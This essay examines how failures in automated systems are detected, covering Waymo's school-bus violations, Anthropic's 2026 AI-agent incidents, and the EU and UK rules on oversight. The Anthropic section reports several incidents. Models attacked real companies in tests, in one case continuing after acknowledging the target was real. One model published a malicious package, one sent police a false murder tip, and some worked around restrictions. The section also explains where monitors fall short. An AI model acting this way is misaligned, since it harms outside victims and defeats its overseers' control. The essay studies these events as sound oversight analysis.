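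NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) lists "Media Reports" as the prompt and one known incident. The agency judged that there had probably been others, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. NHTSA had no routine way to learn about them. A standing federal order requires companies to report certain crashes, but they may not have to report a car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anything.

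Waymo had meanwhile been finding cases itself, through its field monitoring. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the first known case it identified this way was also on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. The report does not name the city, so this may or may not be the Atlanta car.

In October Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. The software had long included a feature that keeps cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted what other vehicles would do. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would then drive on. Each function had a sensible purpose, and the failure came from combining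 them, as at the English chemical reactor.

On 30 October an internal safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, finishing 56 days after the first known event. Nobody outside the company could have found this cause, because it was visible only in the software and its records. The recall report does not say when in October the analysis began, so it is unclear whether Waymo would have acted as quickly without the publicity. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, required Waymo to explain how it had first learned of each incident.

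The school district, Austin ISD, was also counting violations. Its lawyers told Waymo in a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that the district had recorded 19 since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five happened after 5 November, the day Waymo wrote to assure the district that the software updates were in place. In one of those five, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

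These five cases show that Waymo's reassurance was probably premature, but they are weaker evidence against the correction than the letter suggests, because some of the cars did not receive it until 17 November. Waymo also said its cars had "proceeded cautiously when no individuals were in the path of the vehicle", according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. That could be true even of the car that passed the student, who may already have left its path, but the law requires drivers to wait for the bus's signals partly because another child may follow.

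Prompted by the district's letter, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo on 24 November to ask about the 19 cases and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to issue one, and the company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. The recall put the fault on the public record but did not change how the cars drove, because they already had the new software.

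A bus camera recorded another violation in December, and by the time the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January 2026 the district had documented 23, according to Education Week (2026). One of them, on 14 January, involved a bus on a route for children with special needs.

| When | What went wrong | Who noticed | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | A car drove around a bus in Atlanta | A member of the public or the media | Video, then news reports |
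| 22 September 2025 | A car slowed for a bus, then passed it | Waymo | Field monitoring |
| Autumn 2025 | Cars passed buses repeatedly in Austin | School district | Bus cameras |
| October 2025 | The new release had caused a rise in such events | Waymo's engineers | Analysis of fleet data |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | Violations continued after the correction | School district | Bus cameras |
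| 12 January 2026 | An agent wrongly told a car that a bus's signals were off | The district reported the violation; the NTSB made the agent's answer public | Bus cameras, then a federal investigation |
| November 2026 | Most of the incidents NHTSA had counted came after the correction | NHTSA | Review of its own inquiry |

The cameras on Austin's school buses were useful partly because they were separate from Waymo's cars. The fishermen who saw that the Royal Majesty was in the wrong place had the same advantage, but nobody answered their radio calls. The school district, by contrast, could send its evidence to Waymo and get a reply through the company's regulator.

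The cameras also recorded violations whatever their cause. Waymo's recall linked 12 citations to the fault, fewer than the district's 19 violations. Some of the other violations may have come too late for Waymo's list or led to no citation, but some may have had a different cause. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, a district official said that some cars had not stopped at all before reaching the bus, whereas the recall describes cars that slowed or stopped and then went on. The January case had yet another cause, the agent's answer. An engineer who checked only whether the October fault was gone would have missed the January case, but the cameras caught it because they record every car that passes a stop arm. The nuclear industry's symptom-based procedures have the same strength.

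### What one city's cameras can show

The public counts can't be used to rank cities, because they include only the violations that someone detected. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the reports in Atlanta, where school officials knew of six violations, depended on people seeing the cars commit them. A city with no bus cameras and no witnesses would report no violations, even if its Waymos committed many.

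Austin's count is still good evidence that the fault existed elsewhere, because Waymo's cars in Austin and other cities such as Phoenix run closely related software. One human driver ignoring stop arms in Austin would be little evidence about a driver in Phoenix. Waymo's recall covered every driverless car that had received the faulty release. This was a common-cause failure across a whole fleet, and for the same reason one good correction can reach every car within days.

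The count cannot show how often the fault occurred in other cities, because that depends on how many buses the cars meet and how the streets are laid out. Nor can it show whether Waymo was worse than human drivers. For that, one needs

*violation rate* = *illegal passes* ÷ *encounters with stopped buses*

and the cameras supply only the top half. NHTSA's December request asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus.

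Human drivers also often pass stopped school buses illegally. School Transportation News reports a little over 7,000 illegal passes by all drivers in the Austin district, apparently in one year. Waymo's 23 would be about 0.3% of that, so Waymos did better than the average driver only if they made up more than 0.3% of the traffic meeting stopped buses. Koopman roughly calculates that they were perhaps ten times worse. Waymo said in December that its corrected software was better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Checking either claim requires Waymo's actual share of the traffic meeting stopped buses, which is missing.

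### The request to stay off the roads

The district wanted Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. The district's police chief said the company "did not agree with our risk assessment", according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025).

Waymo's main defence is its overall safety record. When its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, announced the recall, he said Waymo's cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. None of the reported school-bus incidents injured a child. If Peña's figure is right, taking the cars off the road for eight hours a day could put passengers into human-driven cars that are more likely to hit someone. A reader replying to Koopman made a similar point, asking whether it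 is worth accepting a car that is much safer overall but worse in a few rare situations.

The argument is serious, but an average over all driving is weak evidence about a rare situation, and this one includes miles driven with earlier software. Koopman argues that if the fault was new in autumn 2025, the safe miles before it did not predict how the new software would behave around school buses. Waymo's own recall report says the fault was new. The company also had choices other than stopping or carrying on unchanged. Koopman suggests that it could have put safety drivers in the cars, or avoided school buses by using the online services that track them.

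He also points out that a person who passed school buses dozens of times would probably have lost their licence, and proposes something like a points system for automated vehicles. Even a very careful fleet that drives four million miles a week would soon exceed a limit designed for one person, so regulators would have to set the limit per mile or, better, per encounter with a bus. Such a rule would be useful because it would establish in advance when a company must stop. In Austin, the organisation that noticed the violations had no power to stop the cars, and the one that could stop them disagreed about the risk.

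### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether a recall had solved the problem. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo reported that every affected car had the correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will examine whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but it has not concluded that the correction failed.

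The problem continued after the correction, according to NHTSA's statement, but the correction may still have helped. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before 17 November, so the period afterwards was probably longer and could have included more incidents even at a lower rate. Austin's figures suggest an improvement. The district recorded 19 violations in roughly the first 13 weeks of the school year and four in the next nine, though those nine weeks included the Christmas holidays.

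At least 14 of those 23 violations happened before the correction began to reach the cars, so NHTSA must have counted a different set of incidents, perhaps including some that happened later, took place in other cities or came from Waymo's records. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA has kept its total confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how far the rate fell.

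Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports this statement and specifies that it refers to citations involving school buses. Waymo's statement is compatible with NHTSA's finding if most of the later incidents happened between November and March. But schools close for much of the summer, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or a person catches it, so the statement is most informative about cities that put cameras on their school buses.

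## AI agents watched by AI monitors: Anthropic's late discoveries of 2026

Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded Waymo's cars from outside, but AI agents rarely have an outside observer. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model chooses an action, software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again, sometimes for many hours without a person taking part. Afterwards, the main evidence is the transcript, which records the actions, the results and usually the model's written reasoning.

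Nobody can read all of these records. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, searched about 481 million transcripts in the summer of 2026. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 4,000 working years, and the runs that mattered most would need more than a minute because they lasted 10 to 34 hours. Companies therefore use software to review the records. A simple program might look for signs of trouble, a language model might read what the program flags, and people see what the model passes on.

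This kind of review can miss a failure because the software never examines the record, because it checks the record for something else, or because a person dismisses the warning. Anthropic's disclosures between July and October 2026 include cases of the first and third, and probably the second.

### Tests that reached real systems

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can attack computer systems. In a "capture-the-flag" exercise, the model must break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular, an outside partner, built some of these exercises. The model's instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet.

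Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two organisations, neither of which knew the connection was open. The report does not explain what each had assumed or which of them had to make sure the connection was closed. It concedes that either could have found the problem by checking every route to the internet before the tests began, or by reading the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly.

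Three models reached real organisations:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four separate runs it attacked the real company, and it obtained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning eventually acknowledged in all four runs that the system was real, but it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python code. Fifteen real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's leaked credentials to get further into its systems.
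- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic had foreseen that a model in such a test might do damage if it got out, so the test environment was meant to be sealed, but nobody had a working way to detect that it wasn't sealed.

In the third case, the agent was in the best position to notice the problem and apparently did. Its decision to stop was weak evidence that the model would do so reliably, because when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

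### Why nobody looked sooner

The earliest of these three incidents happened in April. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that several OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic found suspicious transcripts the same day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day, it had reviewed 141,006 runs and identified all three incidents.

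The earliest case went undetected for about three months, but the search took two days. Anthropic already had the evidence and software capable of finding it, but had no reason to look until another company's accident provided one.

The victims did not warn Anthropic. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. PyPI's security software removed the malicious package after about an hour, much faster than anyone else reacted, but this did not alert Anthropic that its test was connected to the internet.

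*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published on 31 August, says that the company was already monitoring its internal coding agents, but that this effort had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they happened. For most, it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

The models in these tests also ran without the safeguards that block dangerous requests in Anthropic's public products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. This is sensible if the environment is sealed, but it meant that Anthropic relied mostly on sampling to watch some of its least restrained agents.

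Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If reviewers examine a share *f* of the runs and always recognise a bad one, their chance of catching at least one of *n* bad runs is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

The July search found six bad runs, or about one in 23,500. A 10% sample would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of them, and a 1% sample only 6%. The August post does not give the sample sizes. Sampling is much more likely to catch a fault that affects one run in a hundred, so a company that samples will tend to miss its rarer problems.

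### The second search

The July search missed an incident because the AI agent that Anthropic used to choose which transcripts to examine overlooked a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The overlooked set contained a fourth incident, unnoticed since January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems after failing to abort its task.

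METR was useful before it had examined anything, because preparing a complete record for an outsider made Anthropic check whether the record was complete.

Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, including tests unrelated to cybersecurity and records from training. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which Claude then read. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

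Finding the four known incidents is somewhat reassuring because it shows that the search worked on cases like those. But a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen, and the people who designed this search knew what the four looked like.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had meanwhile found a similar problem in its own exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was then its normal practice, so Anthropic's misconfigured connection cannot be the whole explanation for this behaviour.

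### A changed account of what went wrong

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. The models had written in their reasoning that the systems they attacked were simulated, and Anthropic largely accepted this.

In September Anthropic withdrew that judgement and said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model had written. It had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with stronger signs that the environment was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness in pursuing the task.

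The correction matters to anyone who reviews agents, because a transcript contains both the agent's actions and its explanation of them. A reviewer who accepts the explanation may see a harmless exercise in actions that would otherwise look like an attack. Anthropic's staff made roughly this mistake in July, when they had only a few days and were trying to publish quickly.

### The false murder tip

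On 18 July, five days before the first search began, another Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model was Claude Haiku 4.5, and its assignment was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send information to the police. The model filled in the site's form as someone who might know something about a case.

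The instructions banned several kinds of action, but not submitting forms. A list of prohibitions, like an alarm, covers only what its author thought of. Most people would not need a rule against inventing evidence in a murder case, and presumably nobody at Anthropic thought the model would need one.

The police website marked the AI model's fake murder tip as spam, so it never reached the centre that vets such information. The filter prevented harm, but nobody noticed the failure at the time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October, who had not known about it until then.

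| What happened | When | What caught it first | When Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early Opus 4.6 broke into real systems | January | Anthropic's search | August, about seven months later |
| Three other models reached real organisations | From April | Anthropic's search, except that PyPI's software had removed the malicious package | 24 July, up to about three months later |
| Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip | 18 July | The police website's spam filter | 28 September, 72 days later |

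Anthropic published the results of its search of 481 million transcripts more than seven weeks after the tip. Either the search did not include that run, or the software did not flag it for people to review. The second would not be surprising, because the search was for incidents like the break-ins, and the model had filled in a form on a public website.

The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They found no sign of a breach, but said their safeguards did not make it less serious for an AI system to present invented information as a person's knowledge of a killing. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and nine more to tell the police. Shortening the first delay would have required better monitoring, while the second depended on what the company did once it knew.

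Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October, along with others in which Claude had submitted a sensitive form, exploited a basic software flaw or worked around restrictions. Some involved websites run by federal, state and local agencies. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company judges that the known cases had minimal effect and says it notified each agency and briefed the White House. It attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning the model works around an obstacle when it should stop.

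### What Anthropic changed

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and built a classifier, a program that labels actions as acceptable or suspicious, to monitor the tests in real time. According to Anthropic, if a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly obtains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

The company also asked outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards to follow new rules. They should:

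- keep tests off the internet by default and verify this before every evaluation;
- check that the exercise has a solution, because agents that cannot finish a task often look for another way;
- state which systems the model may touch, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access");
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, with a monitor that knows the permitted scope.

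Changing descriptions to instructions takes little effort and is useful. A model told that it has no internet access has reason to think that any website it reaches is fake. If it is instructed not to access the internet, it has reason to stop when it finds that it can reach a website.

These rules focus on cybersecurity tests, but the Philadelphia tip came from an ordinary browsing exercise. After finding the tip, Anthropic shut down the process responsible, added a check to future tests and suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

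The suspension is the strongest of these measures against unanticipated failures because it does not require anyone to guess what a model might do. But it works only if the connection is really closed, and in the spring everyone wrongly assumed that it was. Another drawback is that tests on imitation websites may be a poorer guide to how a model will behave on real ones, where Anthropic's customers use it.

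### Whether one model can watch another

Software can read far more than people can, and it does not tire as Mackworth's radar operators did. When Anthropic tried its monitors on the three July incidents, the new real-time monitors caught them reliably, although some other monitors would have missed one. But a second model adds much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first, just as the Royal Majesty's alarm added nothing once it shared the receiver's error.

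Engineers met this problem long before language models. One way to make software more reliable is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote on each answer. The method relies on the versions failing on different inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification. The programs used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and each had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it.

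They then ran every program on a million randomly generated inputs. Six programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

The students had not copied each other. Some had made the same error in reasoning, and others had made different errors in the same difficult parts of the problem. Having different people write the programs therefore does not guarantee that the programs will fail on different inputs, because some of the difficulty is in the task. The experiment used one problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, so the factor of ten does not carry over to other software. It also did not show that extra versions are useless, since the programs still disagreed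 on many of the inputs where one of them was wrong, and such disagreements can alert people to an error.

Language models have more in common than those students did, since their developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one public set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models tended to make the same errors even when different companies had built them.

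*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, and that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Both results come from questions with known answers, so they are indirect evidence about monitors that read an agent's transcript, but they suggest that buying the monitor from another company will help less than one might hope.

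In 2026, Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 exercise as a simulation to measure something closer to the July incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%, each time after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right about that, so the rates may overstate what these models would do on the real internet. Still, the newer models made the same error often enough to doubt that they would always recognise it in a transcript.

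Showing the evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5 produced a more hopeful finding. Each copy saw a single result from the original run, such as the reply from a website, without anything that had led up to it. The copies were much more likely than the original to take the result as a sign of a real system. They were the same model, but they had not read hours of reasoning that assumed a simulation. Brian Mehler had a similar advantage as a newcomer to the control room at Three Mile Island.

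Independence therefore depends on what a monitor sees as well as on who built it. A company could have one monitor read the whole transcript and another read only the actions and their results. Some checks need no language model. If a test is meant to be offline, any traffic to a public internet address shows that something is wrong, whatever the agent has written about it. An automatic check of the network logs could have caught the open connection in January, and it would have shared almost no errors with Claude. It would not have caught the Philadelphia tip, because that model was allowed to use the internet.

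### The people at the end of the chain

The real-time classifier alerts a human, who must still judge what it found. This is difficult when failures are rare. If a monitor had caught all six bad runs in July and wrongly flagged one harmless run in a thousand, a reviewer would have received about 147 alerts, of which 141 were false. A reviewer who has dismissed twenty alerts in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be false too.

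Anthropic's models practise on tasks called training environments. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find environments that a model can pass by cheating, and a person decides what to do about each warning. By spring 2026, flawed environments were arriving faster than people could fix them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed a correct warning as a false alarm, and the environment stayed in use. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning, which will help if reviewers were careless, but less if they had too many warnings to handle.

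People who use AI agents also choose how to watch them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. A user can approve each action before it happens, or let the agent proceed and interrupt it when something looks wrong. New users let it proceed without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

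The first pair of figures looks like complacency, but the second suggests that many users had changed how they supervised. Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one and seldom needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt to stop it. Letting the agent run may be the better use of attention, because a person asked to approve hundreds of harmless commands will soon stop reading them. But the data record interruptions and not the failures that users missed, so they cannot show which group noticed more. Interrupting also requires somebody to be watching, and nobody was watching closely when Haiku 4.5 wrote to the police.

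### METR's outside review

Nearly everything known about the incidents in Anthropic's own tests comes from Anthropic, which decided what to search for and how to describe the results. In September it signed an agreement for METR to investigate them. Anthropic gave METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and it permitted the employees to share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides can extend it.

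On 20 October, METR published a separate review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because it judged the models not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

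This verdict is more useful than simple agreement because it separates whether the models are dangerous now from whether anyone would notice if they became dangerous. The answer to the first question is reassuring, but it will stop being true as models improve. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

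An outside reviewer such as METR is more independent than a second Claude model, because its staff and incentives differ from Anthropic's and it has no product to release. But METR sees only what Anthropic agrees to show it, months after the events, so it is better placed to find weaknesses in the monitoring than to catch an agent's misbehavior as it happens. Its access also depends on an agreement that Anthropic chose to sign, whereas a legal duty to report incidents applies even to companies that don't want to report them.

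## Two statutes that assign the duty to notice: the EU AI Act and the UK Automated Vehicles Act

Two statutes from 2024 assign duties to watch for failures in automated systems. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design certain AI systems so that people can oversee them, and the organisations using those systems to appoint the overseers. Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act, a car counts as self-driving only if nobody has to watch it.

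### What the AI Act requires

These duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as hiring or credit scoring, or because it is a product that already needs independent safety approval, as many medical devices do. The Act calls the company that develops and sells a system its "provider" and the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, its "deployer".

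*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design and build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to monitor it with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance".

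"Unexpected performance" is broad enough to include failures that no designer imagined. The article limits oversight to risks that arise when a system is used for its intended purpose or misused in foreseeable ways, but within those uses it doesn't limit which kinds of failure count.

Article 14 gives overseers the means to notice a failure, and Article 26 sets out who must do so. It requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and pass relevant information back to the provider.

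Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to a national authority. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly causes death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. This definition excludes near misses, whereas American nuclear plants must report some events that caused no harm.

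Article 14 also requires systems to help overseers stay aware that they may rely on the output too much. This awareness may do little to help them notice failures that trigger no alert, since the training in Skitka's experiment did not reduce the number of such failures that people missed.

For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify each match separately before the deployer acts on it. Separate checks make sense because second checkers become less careful once they see that the first checker is nearly always right. But EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities if they consider the rule disproportionate, and these authorities are among the most likely users.

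### A missed bleed in a hospital

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to find bleeding in head scans and move those scans to the front of the queue. The hospital buys a new scanner that produces slightly smoother images, and the tool's miss rate rises from 5% to 15%. Nobody foresaw this, and no alarm is set up to detect it.

If 40 patients a month have a bleed, the tool now misses six of them instead of two. Six radiologists share the work, so each sees about one miss a month, up from one every three months. They still read every scan and usually find the bleed, but later than they should.

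Because the tool is a medical device, Article 73 leaves most incident reporting to the EU's medical device rules and adds only reports about fundamental rights. The device rules already apply, and they cover incidents that might have caused serious harm. They also require manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could affect the device's balance of benefits and risks. This requirement suits a rising miss rate better than anything in Article 73.

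| Who must act | Trigger | Deadline | How the failure could be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist assigned to oversee the tool | A bleed that the tool did not flag | None in the Act | The radiologist takes it for a chance error |
| Hospital, under Article 26 | Reason to think that the tool presents a risk | Without undue delay, tell the provider and the authority, and stop using the tool | Nobody adds up the misses that six radiologists have seen |
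| Hospital, under Article 26 | A serious incident | Immediately | Staff blame a death on the illness or a busy night |
| Manufacturer, under Article 72 | None; monitoring is continuous | Set by the manufacturer's own plan | The hospital does not send it the final diagnoses |
| Manufacturer, under the device rules | A serious incident that the tool may have caused | 15 days after learning of it, or 10 after a death or an unanticipated serious decline in health | The manufacturer never learns of it |

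The fixed deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so they do not limit how long it may take to learn of one. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false murder tip and another nine to tell the Philadelphia police. A 15-day limit would have applied only to those nine days, and Anthropic would have met it.

Article 72 is the provision most likely to get the failure noticed sooner. A manufacturer that received final diagnoses from 50 hospitals could see that misses had risen only at those with a new scanner. If it recorded only how often the tool flagged a scan, it would see four fewer flags a month at this hospital and could easily mistake the drop for ordinary variation.

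### Dates and guidance

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and until 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported that month. The hospital's tool falls under the later date. Even then, systems already on the market will be largely exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities will eventually have to comply for older systems too.

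The Commission proposed the delay partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. It was also late with its own guidance on reporting serious incidents, which the Act required by August 2025. It published a draft for comment that September. The Act called for a standard template for providers' monitoring plans by February 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the template with guidance, which would give providers more freedom to decide what to monitor. In the hospital example, a provider could use that freedom to leave final diagnoses out of its plan, and would then miss the fault.

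### Green's objection and the replies

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that rules like Article 14 misjudge what people can do. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. People defer to bad advice, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often do so in the wrong cases.

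Green's second claim is that such rules also cause harm. The promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm, and it shifts responsibility from the people who chose the algorithm to the people assigned to check it. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case before it went ahead.

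One reply is that Green's evidence shows how people perform under particular conditions, and that organisations can change those conditions. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, summarise them:

- causal power, meaning that the overseer can intervene;
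- epistemic access, meaning that the overseer knows enough to recognise the risk and reduce it;
- self-control, which a tired or drunk person may lack;
- fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer wants to do the job properly.

These conditions help explain why different watchers failed. Rafaela Vasquez could have braked at any moment but was not trying to watch the road, so more motivation would have helped. More information would have helped the Lion Air pilots, who were trying hard to save their aircraft but did not know that MCAS existed.

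But organisations may not be able to meet these four conditions. Epistemic access is especially difficult for unanticipated failures, because nobody can tell the overseer what to look for. Green could accept all four and still say that most of the policies he studied do little to secure them.

In workshops, Faas and colleagues gave each of four three-person groups 20 minutes to check an AI's grades on 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. This probably makes better use of limited time, but it directs attention away from answers on which nobody expects the AI to be wrong. The workshops were meant to generate ideas for better screens, so they did not measure how many errors people caught.

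Another reply is to test oversight before relying on it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper on Article 14, describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. An experiment would supply the evidence that Green wants. A hospital could satisfy a checklist by appointing a trained radiologist, even if that radiologist notices no failures.

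To show with 95% confidence that overseers miss fewer than one error in ten, a tester would need them to catch all 29 of 29 planted errors. If real errors occur once in a thousand cases, planting them at the same rate would take 29,000 cases. Planting errors more often would require fewer cases, but people catch a larger share of targets when targets are common, so the test would overstate how well the overseers perform. The test would also include only errors that the tester had thought of.

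Green's objection therefore remains strong against relying on a single overseer to catch failures nobody foresaw. It is weaker against Articles 26 and 72, which also require organisations to monitor performance over time. This monitoring is closer to the institutional oversight Green prefers, although the Act does not include the public review he wants.

### When a car drives itself in law

British lawmakers reached a conclusion about drivers similar to Green's about overseers. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel "autonomously", safely and legally. A car travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". Uber's test car in Tempe would not have qualified, because its safety depended on Vasquez watching the road and being ready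 to intervene.

Under the Act, a "user-in-charge" is a person in a position to take control of an authorised car that is driving itself. They commit no offence arising from the way the car drives, but they still have a driver's other responsibilities, such as being sober and holding a licence. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that they must stay awake in the driving seat but need not look at the road. They may watch the car's built-in screen but may not use a mobile phone.

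If the car needs the person to drive, it issues a "transition demand". It must keep driving safely while the person prepares to take over, and give a further signal when the time allowed for this runs out. From then on the person is responsible for the driving, even if they have not taken the wheel. The car must still deal safely with a person who does not respond.

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, whose 2022 joint report led to the Act, found too little reliable evidence to set a length for this period. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires at least ten seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels about 310 metres. Some of the people the commissions consulted doubted that anyone could safely take over a moving car without much more warning than that.

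### Failures that trigger no request

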